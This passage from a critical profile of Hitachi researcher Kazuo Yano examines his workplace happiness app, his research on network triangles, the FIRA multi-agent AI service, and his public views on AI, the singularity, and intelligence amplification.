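The app's emphasis on contact between colleagues follows from four features that, according to Yano, all organisations with a high happiness score share. Hitachi abbreviates them as FINE:

- Flat: ties form a mesh, instead of running through a few well-connected people.
- Improvised: people have many short conversations, of about five minutes.
- Non-verbal: people's bodies move in step with one another.
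- Equal: participants in a meeting speak for similar lengths of time.

Yano attributes this to people in such organisations feeling free to raise concerns with colleagues and superiors. He argues that people rarely put trust or suspicion into words, but unconsciously match or fail to match each other's movements, as babies do before they can speak. An accelerometer can detect whether their movements match.

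Yano described the third feature as synchrony in 2020, but his 2021 slides and Kawabata's profile describe it as the body moving during conversation. These are different measurements, because two people can both gesture a lot without moving in step. A company trying to improve on one might not improve on the other.

The evidence is also narrower than Yano's word "universally" suggests. His slides attribute the four features to the same ten departments that produced the happiness index, and he does not report how well each feature predicted happiness on its own. The features could also be results of happiness, since people who get on well chat more often and interrupt each other less. A manager who imposes equal speaking time on a resentful team may therefore not make it happier.

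### Psychological capital and the app's trials

In the app's main trials, Hitachi judged success by a questionnaire on psychological capital, not by movement. Fred Luthans, a management scholar at the University of Nebraska, led the work of developing this measure. It has four parts, often shortened to HERO: hope (finding a way forward), efficacy (acting with confidence), resilience (standing up to difficulty) and optimism (seeing the bright side). In Luthans's research, high scores are associated with better performance, better health and lower staff turnover.

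In 2019 Hitachi announced the results of four rounds of what it called a "work-style festival", in which a total of about 4,300 people from 83 companies took part. Each round lasted about three weeks. People joined in teams of at least five, declared a daily challenge in the app and competed for the highest team score on the happiness index. They filled in the questionnaire before and after. Hitachi reported that psychological capital rose by about 33%, which it equated to a 10% rise in operating profit.

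According to a footnote, the 33% is a share of the standard deviation between teams, so the average gain was a third of the typical distance between a team and the overall average. In the raw scores on Yano's slides, the total of the four parts rose 3%, from 16.94 to 17.46. Hope and resilience each gained 0.16 points, optimism 0.11 and efficacy 0.08. The gain would look even smaller against the differences between individuals, which are normally wider than those between team averages. The profit figure comes from putting the gain into a formula in a book by Luthans, not from any company's accounts.

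Hitachi describes no comparison group. A trial of this kind can show that people are willing to use an app and that their answers improve while they do, and with thousands of participants the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trial can't show that the app caused it. The participants knew that the exercise was supposed to make work better, their employers had signed up for it, and a three-week contest between teams may improve people's mood regardless of the software. If people who disliked the app stopped answering, the average would rise even though nobody had changed. The slides also show that the "before" questionnaire took place on day 2 and the "after" one on day 17, while the contest was still fresh. Letting half the teams start three weeks later would easily have provided a comparison group.

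### Triangles and the books

Yano's later work concentrates on whether the colleagues an employee talks to regularly also talk to each other. If two of them do, they form a triangle with the employee; if they don't, the ties form a V with the employee at the point. Someone with four regular contacts has six pairs of contacts, and so can be part of up to six triangles. Network researchers call the share of these pairs that are connected the clustering coefficient.

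Yano studied this pattern with Lee, Sato and Miyake in a 2022 paper in *Scientific Reports*, using the same depression questionnaire as the work on the happiness index. Hitachi's *"Happiness App" Proved to Improve Vertical, Horizontal, and Diagonal Communication at Workplace* (2022) summarises the result. Among 449 employees, depressive symptoms were unrelated to how many colleagues a person talked to or how often, but were more common among people whose contacts did not talk to each other. This is a correlation. Someone who is becoming depressed may withdraw from group conversations first, and a job that involves dealing with separate teams may be stressful for other reasons.

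The company then tested whether the app could create triangles, this time with a comparison group. It divided an organisation of about 250 people in two. For the first month, everyone chose freely whom to encourage. In the second month, one half kept choosing freely, while the app sorted the other half into teams of three or four that mixed ranks and departments. The pattern of contact barely changed in the half that kept choosing freely. In the half sorted into teams, Hitachi reported new triangles for 33% of the employees whose contacts had previously had weak ties to one another.

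The comparison group makes this a better trial than the earlier ones, though Hitachi does not say whether it assigned people to the groups at random. The problem is the outcome, because members of a three-person team who all message each other form a triangle by definition. The trial therefore mainly shows that people did what the app asked. Hitachi says the result raises hopes of reducing the risk of mental illness, but it does not report measuring anyone's mental health.

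Yano made the pattern the subject of *トリニティ組織* ("Trinity Organisation"), which Soshisha published on July 8, 2025. According to the National Diet Library's record, the book's central claim is that happy and productive organisations contain more triangles. The publisher's summary describes this as the result of 21 years of analysis and a trillion pieces of data. The opening chapter argues that people can feel isolated even when surrounded by others, and that the amount of communication makes no difference. Yano wants companies to add sideways and diagonal ties to the vertical ones between managers and subordinates. The sensor data do not show whether this would help. To find out, a company would have to deliberately change some people's ties and measure how they fared.

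Hitachi's *生成AI時代に成長する組織、カギは三角形にある* ("Organisations that grow in the age of generative AI: the key is the triangle") presents Yano's book as a development of his previous one, *予測不能の時代* ("The Age of Unpredictability", 2021). There he argued that data describe only the past, so nobody can read the future from them. Instead of the plan-do-check-act cycle that many companies use, he proposed a cycle of predicting from past data, noticing where reality departs from the prediction, and giving priority to those places. A failed prediction is then useful as an early sign of change.

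### FIRA

On August 26, 2025, Happiness Planet and Hitachi launched FIRA, a generative AI service for senior managers and corporate planners. The name combines Firenze, the Italian name for Florence, with *arche*, Greek for a first principle. Yano believes Renaissance Florence produced so many geniuses because patrons and guilds brought people from different fields together, and he wanted software that would do the same. He was also motivated by his experience running a company, which had taught him that chief executives are lonely because everyone they consult has a position to protect.

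FIRA contains about 600 agents, each a role played by a large language model. Yano designed them himself. They include a "Super CFO" for finance, a "Dr. Innovator" for radical ideas, and specialists in fields such as psychology, history and philosophy. Five are modelled on real people: the former athlete Dai Tamesue, the writer Shu Yamaguchi, the mental trainer Asami Kuru, the executive Yuki Takahashi and Yano.

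Hitachi's *最良のコンサルタントは生成AIの中にいる* ("The best consultant is inside generative AI"), an interview with Yano, explains how a session works. The user enters a question, which can be vague. Yano's example is a request for takeover targets that the company has never considered. The software picks agents that suit the subject and generates a discussion among them. A facilitator program controls who speaks, in what order and for how long. It also controls the discussion's direction and emotional tone, and can replace agents as the subject shifts. The user can read or listen to the discussion and step in to redirect it.

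Hitachi calls the agents "self-developing" and compares them to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself. The comparison is loose, because AlphaZero learned from winning and losing, and a discussion of who should succeed the company president has no final score. Hitachi acknowledges that the approach was hard to transfer to business, where the rules are vague. Yano says he got around the problem by describing creativity with "quantum algebra", mathematics borrowed from quantum theory, but he does not explain how the software uses it. Hitachi describes the agents as refining their contributions during a discussion, with no additional training data.

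The main evidence for FIRA is a test reported in Hitachi's *Self-developing AI service "Happiness Planet FIRA" goes live* (2025). FIRA and 13 widely used AI models answered questions on ten management themes. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, graded the answers with their sources hidden, giving 1 to 8 points on each of seven criteria, including surprise, depth and metacognition. FIRA's T-score was 27 points, or 2.7 standard deviations, above the average of the other models. On the original scale, the other models ranged from "somewhat low" to "somewhat high", and FIRA was close to "very high".

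That is a large gap, but the companies that sell FIRA also set the test. Answers score low if anyone could easily think of them and high if they expand the user's thinking, which is what the companies built FIRA to do. A surprising and deep answer can still be bad advice. No executives graded the answers, and nobody tested the advice in practice. Newer models have since overtaken the 13 competitors, which date from 2025.

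The test also does not show that discussion among agents produced the better answers. FIRA generates many contributions for each question, and Hitachi does not say that it gave the other models the same computing time. A fair comparison would give the model underlying FIRA an equal amount of computing to draft, criticise and revise its own answer, or to write many answers and choose the best. Testing the 600 roles without discussion would show how much of the gain comes from the roles alone. The analogy with Florence raises a related doubt, because agents that run on the same language model share its knowledge and blind spots whatever their roles, while Leonardo and Machiavelli had learned different things.

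The launch announcement gives no price and names no customers. Yano's interview includes one anecdote, about a company president who asked FIRA how to think about a successor and said that nobody else would have answered so frankly. Yano calls the service an intelligence amplifier, meaning that it should extend managers' thinking and not replace it.

### The 2020 award and current posts

The IEEE gave Yano its Frederik Philips Award in 2020 for his leadership in developing "human-centric IoT technology" and applying it in the electronics industry. IoT, the internet of things, refers to connected devices such as sensors. IEEE (2020) credits him with designing wearable devices, and the algorithms to interpret their data, well before such products were common, but the citation does not mention happiness.

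In August 2025 Yano was representative director and chief executive of Happiness Planet and a Hitachi Fellow. Hitachi reports that later that year he presented FIRA, again as a Fellow, at CEATEC, a Japanese technology exhibition. The IEEE listed him as a Hitachi corporate officer in 2020, and Hitachi's articles from the early 2020s describe him as a visiting professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, which became part of the Institute of Science Tokyo in October 2024. The 2025 FIRA announcement includes neither the corporate officer title nor any university post.

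## Yano's public views on AI

Yano became a prominent speaker on AI in the mid-2010s, as Hitachi began to sell it. In an April 2016 essay for Hitachi's technical journal, he wrote that he gave 500 talks and presentations on AI a year, and that nobody could yet see its full effect on business and society. His views mostly concern which tasks people should keep doing themselves, and he formed many of these views while developing one product.

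### The multi-purpose AI and the retail store

That product was Hitachi AI Technology/H, which Yano called a multi-purpose AI. Other systems of the time each did one job, such as recommending products or playing chess. In Hitachi's *Enterprises of the Future Will Need Multi-purpose AIs*, an interview from 2016, he explained how a single program could serve a shop, a warehouse or a call centre:

1. A person picks the outcome, a number such as daily sales, and supplies data that might bear on it.
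2. The software generates millions of hypotheses about what raises the outcome.
3. It checks them against past data and discards those that do not fit.
4. It combines the remaining factors into conditions under which the outcome should improve.

The main technical obstacle was that outcomes are scarce while other data are plentiful. Yano gave the example of golf, where a round produces 18 scores, one per hole, but a motion sensor can record tens of thousands of readings per hole. Nobody can directly correlate data on such different scales. Normally a person guesses which summary might be useful, such as the number of practice swings, and compares it with the score. Yano wanted the software to generate the summaries, so that the results would not depend on what people had already thought of. Yano, Watanabe and colleagues (2013) had earlier described such a program as a machine for discovering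 hypotheses that improve business results.

His standard example was a shop experiment that Hitachi announced in October 2012. The people in charge chose to raise average spending per customer, not the number of customers. The researchers combined data on employee and customer behaviour with data on the shop's performance, and the software generated more than 6,000 indices from them, according to Hitachi's *Analytics technology to identify performance raising measures based on employee/customer behavior* (2013). Hitachi's technical journal later reported that the analysis found a "hot spot" for shop staff and that average sales per customer rose 15%. When his interviewer at Dentsu-ho remarked that measures the retail trade had long relied on turned out to have little effect, Yano replied that he had seen this so often in other industries that he was used to it.

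As with Hitachi's later workplace app, a search this wide also turns up chance correlations. About 300 of the 6,000 indices would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none were related to spending. Changing where the staff stood was therefore the most valuable part of the experiment, because it tested the finding instead of only fitting it to past sales. It also helps rule out the possibility that employees gathered where the big spenders already were. But a rise in spending at one shop could still be partly due to the season, or to staff trying harder because they knew about the experiment.

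Yano told Dentsu-ho that the result held only for that store under those conditions, and that even a change of season could alter it. The 15% therefore can't be used to predict results at another shop. In 2018 Hitachi reported that sales and spending per customer rose 4–5% at an online supermarket that used AI in its marketing. The company's other examples include 8% higher productivity in a warehouse and 27% more orders at a call centre, which is separate from the 27% figure in its later sales trial.

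### Leap learning

Yano named the technique behind the product "leap learning". He defined it in a lecture, *"Leap learning" surpasses "supervised learning"* (Yano, 2017), by contrasting it with supervised learning, the method behind most AI of the time. In supervised learning, a program receives many paired examples, such as photographs with the label "cat", and works out a rule that connects the two. Business data do not come in such pairs. For example, a shop has one sales total for the day and thousands of records of what happened during it. Leap learning, which Hitachi patented, connects one outcome with many inputs.

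Other researchers had been studying this problem, in which one label covers many inputs, since the 1990s under the name multiple-instance learning. Yano has also used his own term, "leap learning", in another sense. In 2019 Hitachi explained it as using past experience to explore unknown situations, and said that people too often neglect the exploring.

A robot that Yano liked to show audiences illustrates this second meaning. His team put a small robot with a motor, a gyroscope and movable knees on a swing, connected it to the AI and set a wider swing as the goal. The software had no instructions on how to swing. The robot moved at random at first, and the software recorded when bending its knees made it go higher. It found the technique people use, and then a new one with two knee-bends in each swing. In a 2019 demonstration, a robot hanging from a gymnastic bar went through the same stages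 and was swinging better than a person within minutes. Yano drew the lesson that people stop experimenting once they are comfortable.

This is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher score. It suits a swing because every attempt takes seconds, a failure does no harm and the physics never changes. A shop has to wait a day or more for each result, while its customers and the weather change. Random experiments on employees or customers also burden people who did not choose to take part. Yano pointed out that the same program also ran in the warehouse, but that does not make the two problems equally easy to learn.

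### The argument against the singularity

In the 2015 Dentsu-ho interview, Yano called the usual discussion of the singularity "fundamentally flawed". He took the term to mean that AI will surpass people in the near future. His argument has four steps:

1. Computers could outperform people in everything only by acquiring all human knowledge.
2. That would require the cost of acquiring information to fall to zero, which is impossible.
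3. People sense their surroundings for free, so a computer can never collect the same information more cheaply.
4. Some important information will therefore always be known only to people, who should use AI as a partner.

The first step is mistaken, because surpassing someone does not require knowing everything that person knows. A good doctor can diagnose a patient without sharing the patient's memories. A computer might reason so much better from the information it has that what it lacks rarely matters, or it might ask for what it needs.

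Yano is right that obtaining information always takes resources, but this is worthwhile whenever the information is worth more than the resources used. He also left out that once one computer has the data, thousands of others can copy it using very few resources, while every person has to learn separately. He supported this step of his argument by saying that AI cannot transcend the laws of physics. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature, but the limit is tiny and applies to brains as well.

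Human perception also costs money. An employer who sends someone to look at something pays for that person's time, though looking seems free when the person is already in the room. The same is true of machines that are already there. Happiness Planet's app uses the accelerometer in a phone that the employee bought for other reasons, so each extra reading costs almost nothing. Yano's sensors even recorded things that their wearers had not noticed, such as how long each stretch of movement lasted.

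Mathematics is the clearest counterexample, because its problems need almost no local information, so mathematicians get little protection from being able to see and hear their surroundings. The statement of a problem may fit on one line, and most of the relevant knowledge is in print. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

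Many people use "singularity" differently, to mean that AI will design better AI, which will design better AI in turn. Yano's argument hardly applies to this version, because software research needs computing power and experiments but little of the information that people pick up by living among other people.

A narrower claim about access to knowledge still holds. A manager may know why two departments distrust each other, or which customer is about to leave, and a computer cannot use that knowledge until someone records it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners could never gather everything that people know about their own time and place. This gives people a reason to stay involved in decisions that depend on such knowledge. It does not limit what AI can do, and the reason weakens as people give their software more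 information.

### What Yano concluded from Go

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yano told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT that the media had seriously misunderstood the match by reporting it as a machine's victory over a human. In his view, a group of people who analysed the game systematically with computers had beaten a person who relied on skill and experience. This account credits the right people, but they could not have beaten Lee without the program, and the match showed that people can build something that plays Go better than they do.

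A year later, in *Business is exactly what AI does best* (Yano, 2017), Yano drew a more useful lesson from AlphaGo. Experts had expected computers to be strong near the end of a game of Go, when few moves remain and a machine can calculate them all. AlphaGo was already strong in the middle, where it made moves that looked like mistakes until several turns later. People had assumed that a position too complex for a computer to calculate would favour a human, but it might be even harder for the human. Yano concluded that AI does best on complex problems where people rely on experience and the result is a number, and that it fails where nobody can express the desired result as a number.

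This rule has held up better than his argument against the singularity. A proof is not a number, but it is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. The rule works less well for business, which he thought met all three conditions, because a company cannot rerun a bad quarter the way a Go program can play millions of games under fixed rules. Yano later accepted much of this. He told Hitachi in 2025 that self-learning had worked for Go and the swing but was hard to transfer to management.

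In another 2017 lecture, *AI becomes useful when it is linked to real world data*, Yano (2017) argued that AI brings limited benefit without data from actual operations, and that Hitachi's railways, power plants and hospitals gave the company an advantage over American internet companies. Large language models, which learn mainly from text, have since proved useful in many of the same industries. Yano's own FIRA depends on the general knowledge in such a model.

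### Diversity instead of uniform rules

Yano's most distinctive claim is that AI should free people from uniform rules. In *AI is a mechanism for creating diversity* (Yano, 2017), he argued that twentieth-century organisations made everyone follow the same procedure because exceptions were expensive to manage. Conventional software kept this uniformity because it does exactly what its code specifies. A multi-purpose AI behaves differently when given different data, so each branch of a company can have a method that suits its staff, history and customers. The organisation then needs to agree only on the outcome. Yano called this "outcome thinking" and compared it to evolution, which in his reading of Darwin produces diversity rather than progress.

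For society as a whole, he proposed happiness as the outcome. His argument is weakest here, because a single measure for everyone is itself a uniform rule. Branches may be free to choose their methods, but they will all converge on whatever raises the score, even if it makes no one happier. Someone also has to choose the outcome. In the 2012 experiment, higher spending per customer was good for the shop but not necessarily for the customers.

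Besides saving management costs, uniform rules let people know in advance how an employer or an official will treat them, and give them a rule to cite if the treatment is unfair. An employee whose working hours come from a calculation specific to one office has less to cite. Yano's case is strongest for decisions such as where to put stock in a warehouse, where no one has a right to a particular answer.

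### Goals, responsibility and jobs

Yano's division of labour between people and AI followed from the design of the product. He told Dentsu-ho that people decide what to aim for, what data to provide and what to do with the results, and that they bear responsibility for the consequences. Around 2017 he presented a scale of AI. At its highest level, a system would define the scope of problems in corporate strategy or city planning, but it would still work towards an outcome given in advance.

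Responsibility is harder to bear when the person cannot judge the advice. A manager who receives one recommendation drawn from a million hypotheses may have no way to tell a real cause from a coincidence. In 2015 Yano described working out what the problem is as a job for people, but he has since given part of that job to AI. FIRA accepts vague questions and helps to define the problem. In 2025 he said that AI that only makes judgements within limits set by people is only a substitute for them, and that anyone who can state a problem clearly already more or less knows the answer.

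His view of AI's effect on employment has changed less. In 2015 he said that every major technology changes which jobs exist, that AI would do the same, and that the task was to ensure a smooth transition. He expected new occupations to appear, such as using AI to develop businesses. He told Japan SPOTLIGHT in 2016 that he wanted to reduce misunderstandings that might turn people against AI, "such as AI taking human job opportunities". By 2025 he was saying more directly that some work is unfit for human beings, so AI will take some jobs, and that this is acceptable.

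The historical pattern he relied on is real, but new jobs may go to different people in different places, and he did not explain how the soft landing would work. People also may not be better than AI at the new jobs. He was least convincing on inequality, which he called the cost of economic freedom and thought AI would neither increase nor reduce. Governments can limit inequality, as he implied, but technology still affects it. Even if laws stay the same, software that does clerks' work lowers demand for clerks and raises the income of the software's owner.

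### Regulation and risk

Yano gave the keynote speech at one of the round tables held in Japan by the AI World Society, the Michael Dukakis Institute's initiative on AI. According to the institute's *Dr. Kazuo Yano Recommends "Endlessly Experimenting"*, he argued that AI threatens to replace rules more than labour, and that AI policy should be "outcome-oriented" instead of "rule-driven". The institute's profile *Kazuo Yano* also lists him as a member of the initiative's Standards and Practice Committee.

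This is a general principle, not a proposal for a particular law. It suits small, frequent harms, because regulators can observe them and adjust, but it is poorly suited to rare disasters, because a regulator who waits for outcomes has no data until one happens. Yano gave the same reason in 2016 when he said that AI would struggle with events such as earthquakes.

Yano does not set out a position on catastrophic risk from AI, or on how to keep advanced systems under control, in any of these interviews and lectures, and his silence is not evidence of one. He said in passing in 2016 that he expected cyberattacks to become a contest of AI against AI. In another passing remark, in 2017, he called stories about machines taking people's jobs, or building other machines and controlling humans, "fantasies" that were "quite unhealthy", and added that what AI can and cannot do is clearly defined. He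 offered no further argument against the possibility of losing control.

### From generative AI to intelligence amplification

In a talk at the CEATEC exhibition in October 2025, Yano declared that the era of generative AI was over. Hitachi summarised his alternative as intelligence amplification, the idea behind FIRA. In the title of its report on the talk, Hitachi quoted him as saying that creativity is at the core of happiness.

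Yano had explained his reasoning that summer, when he launched FIRA. He argued that a large language model contains an extraordinary amount of knowledge, but that knowledge alone creates nothing. Creativity, in his view, means combining knowledge from different fields so that it takes on a new meaning. He also argued that ordinary generative AI gives smooth, general answers because its developers have tried to remove bias, which also removes the sharp or eccentric ideas an executive might need. Yano sells a product he designed to supply such ideas, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that ordinary generative AI lacks them.

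Yano presumably meant by the slogan that the next advance would come from how people use the models. He cannot have meant that the technology is obsolete, because FIRA is a generative AI service and he said in the same 2025 interview that generative AI would fundamentally transform society and business. His claim that the models decisively lack creativity looks weaker after 2026. Disproving a conjecture that had stood for 80 years takes more than summarizing what is already known, although a checkable proof is a different kind of achievement from a good business strategy.

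Yano also said that he had heard of nobody else exploring this direction, but the American engineer Douglas Engelbart had set out a programme for it in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). By about 2017, Yano had described the worker of the future as "Human 3.0", a person whose abilities AI amplifies, who would follow the specialised and standardised workers of earlier centuries. Digital Watch's *Wider AI applications take centre stage at Japan's CEATEC electronics show* reported that many of the more than 800 organisations at the event where Yano spoke were promoting AI that augments people instead of replacing them.

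Amplifying one person's work can also mean replacing someone else's. Yano compares FIRA to 600 excellent subordinates and calls it the best consultant an executive could have. If he is right, the executive will need fewer human consultants and perhaps fewer subordinates. The executive may also lose some skills. Yano noted in 2015 that Plato had criticised writing as harmful, and that people who rely on a new tool lose some abilities while gaining others. A fair test of intelligence amplification would therefore measure how well managers make decisions with the software, and how well they make them without it after a year of use.
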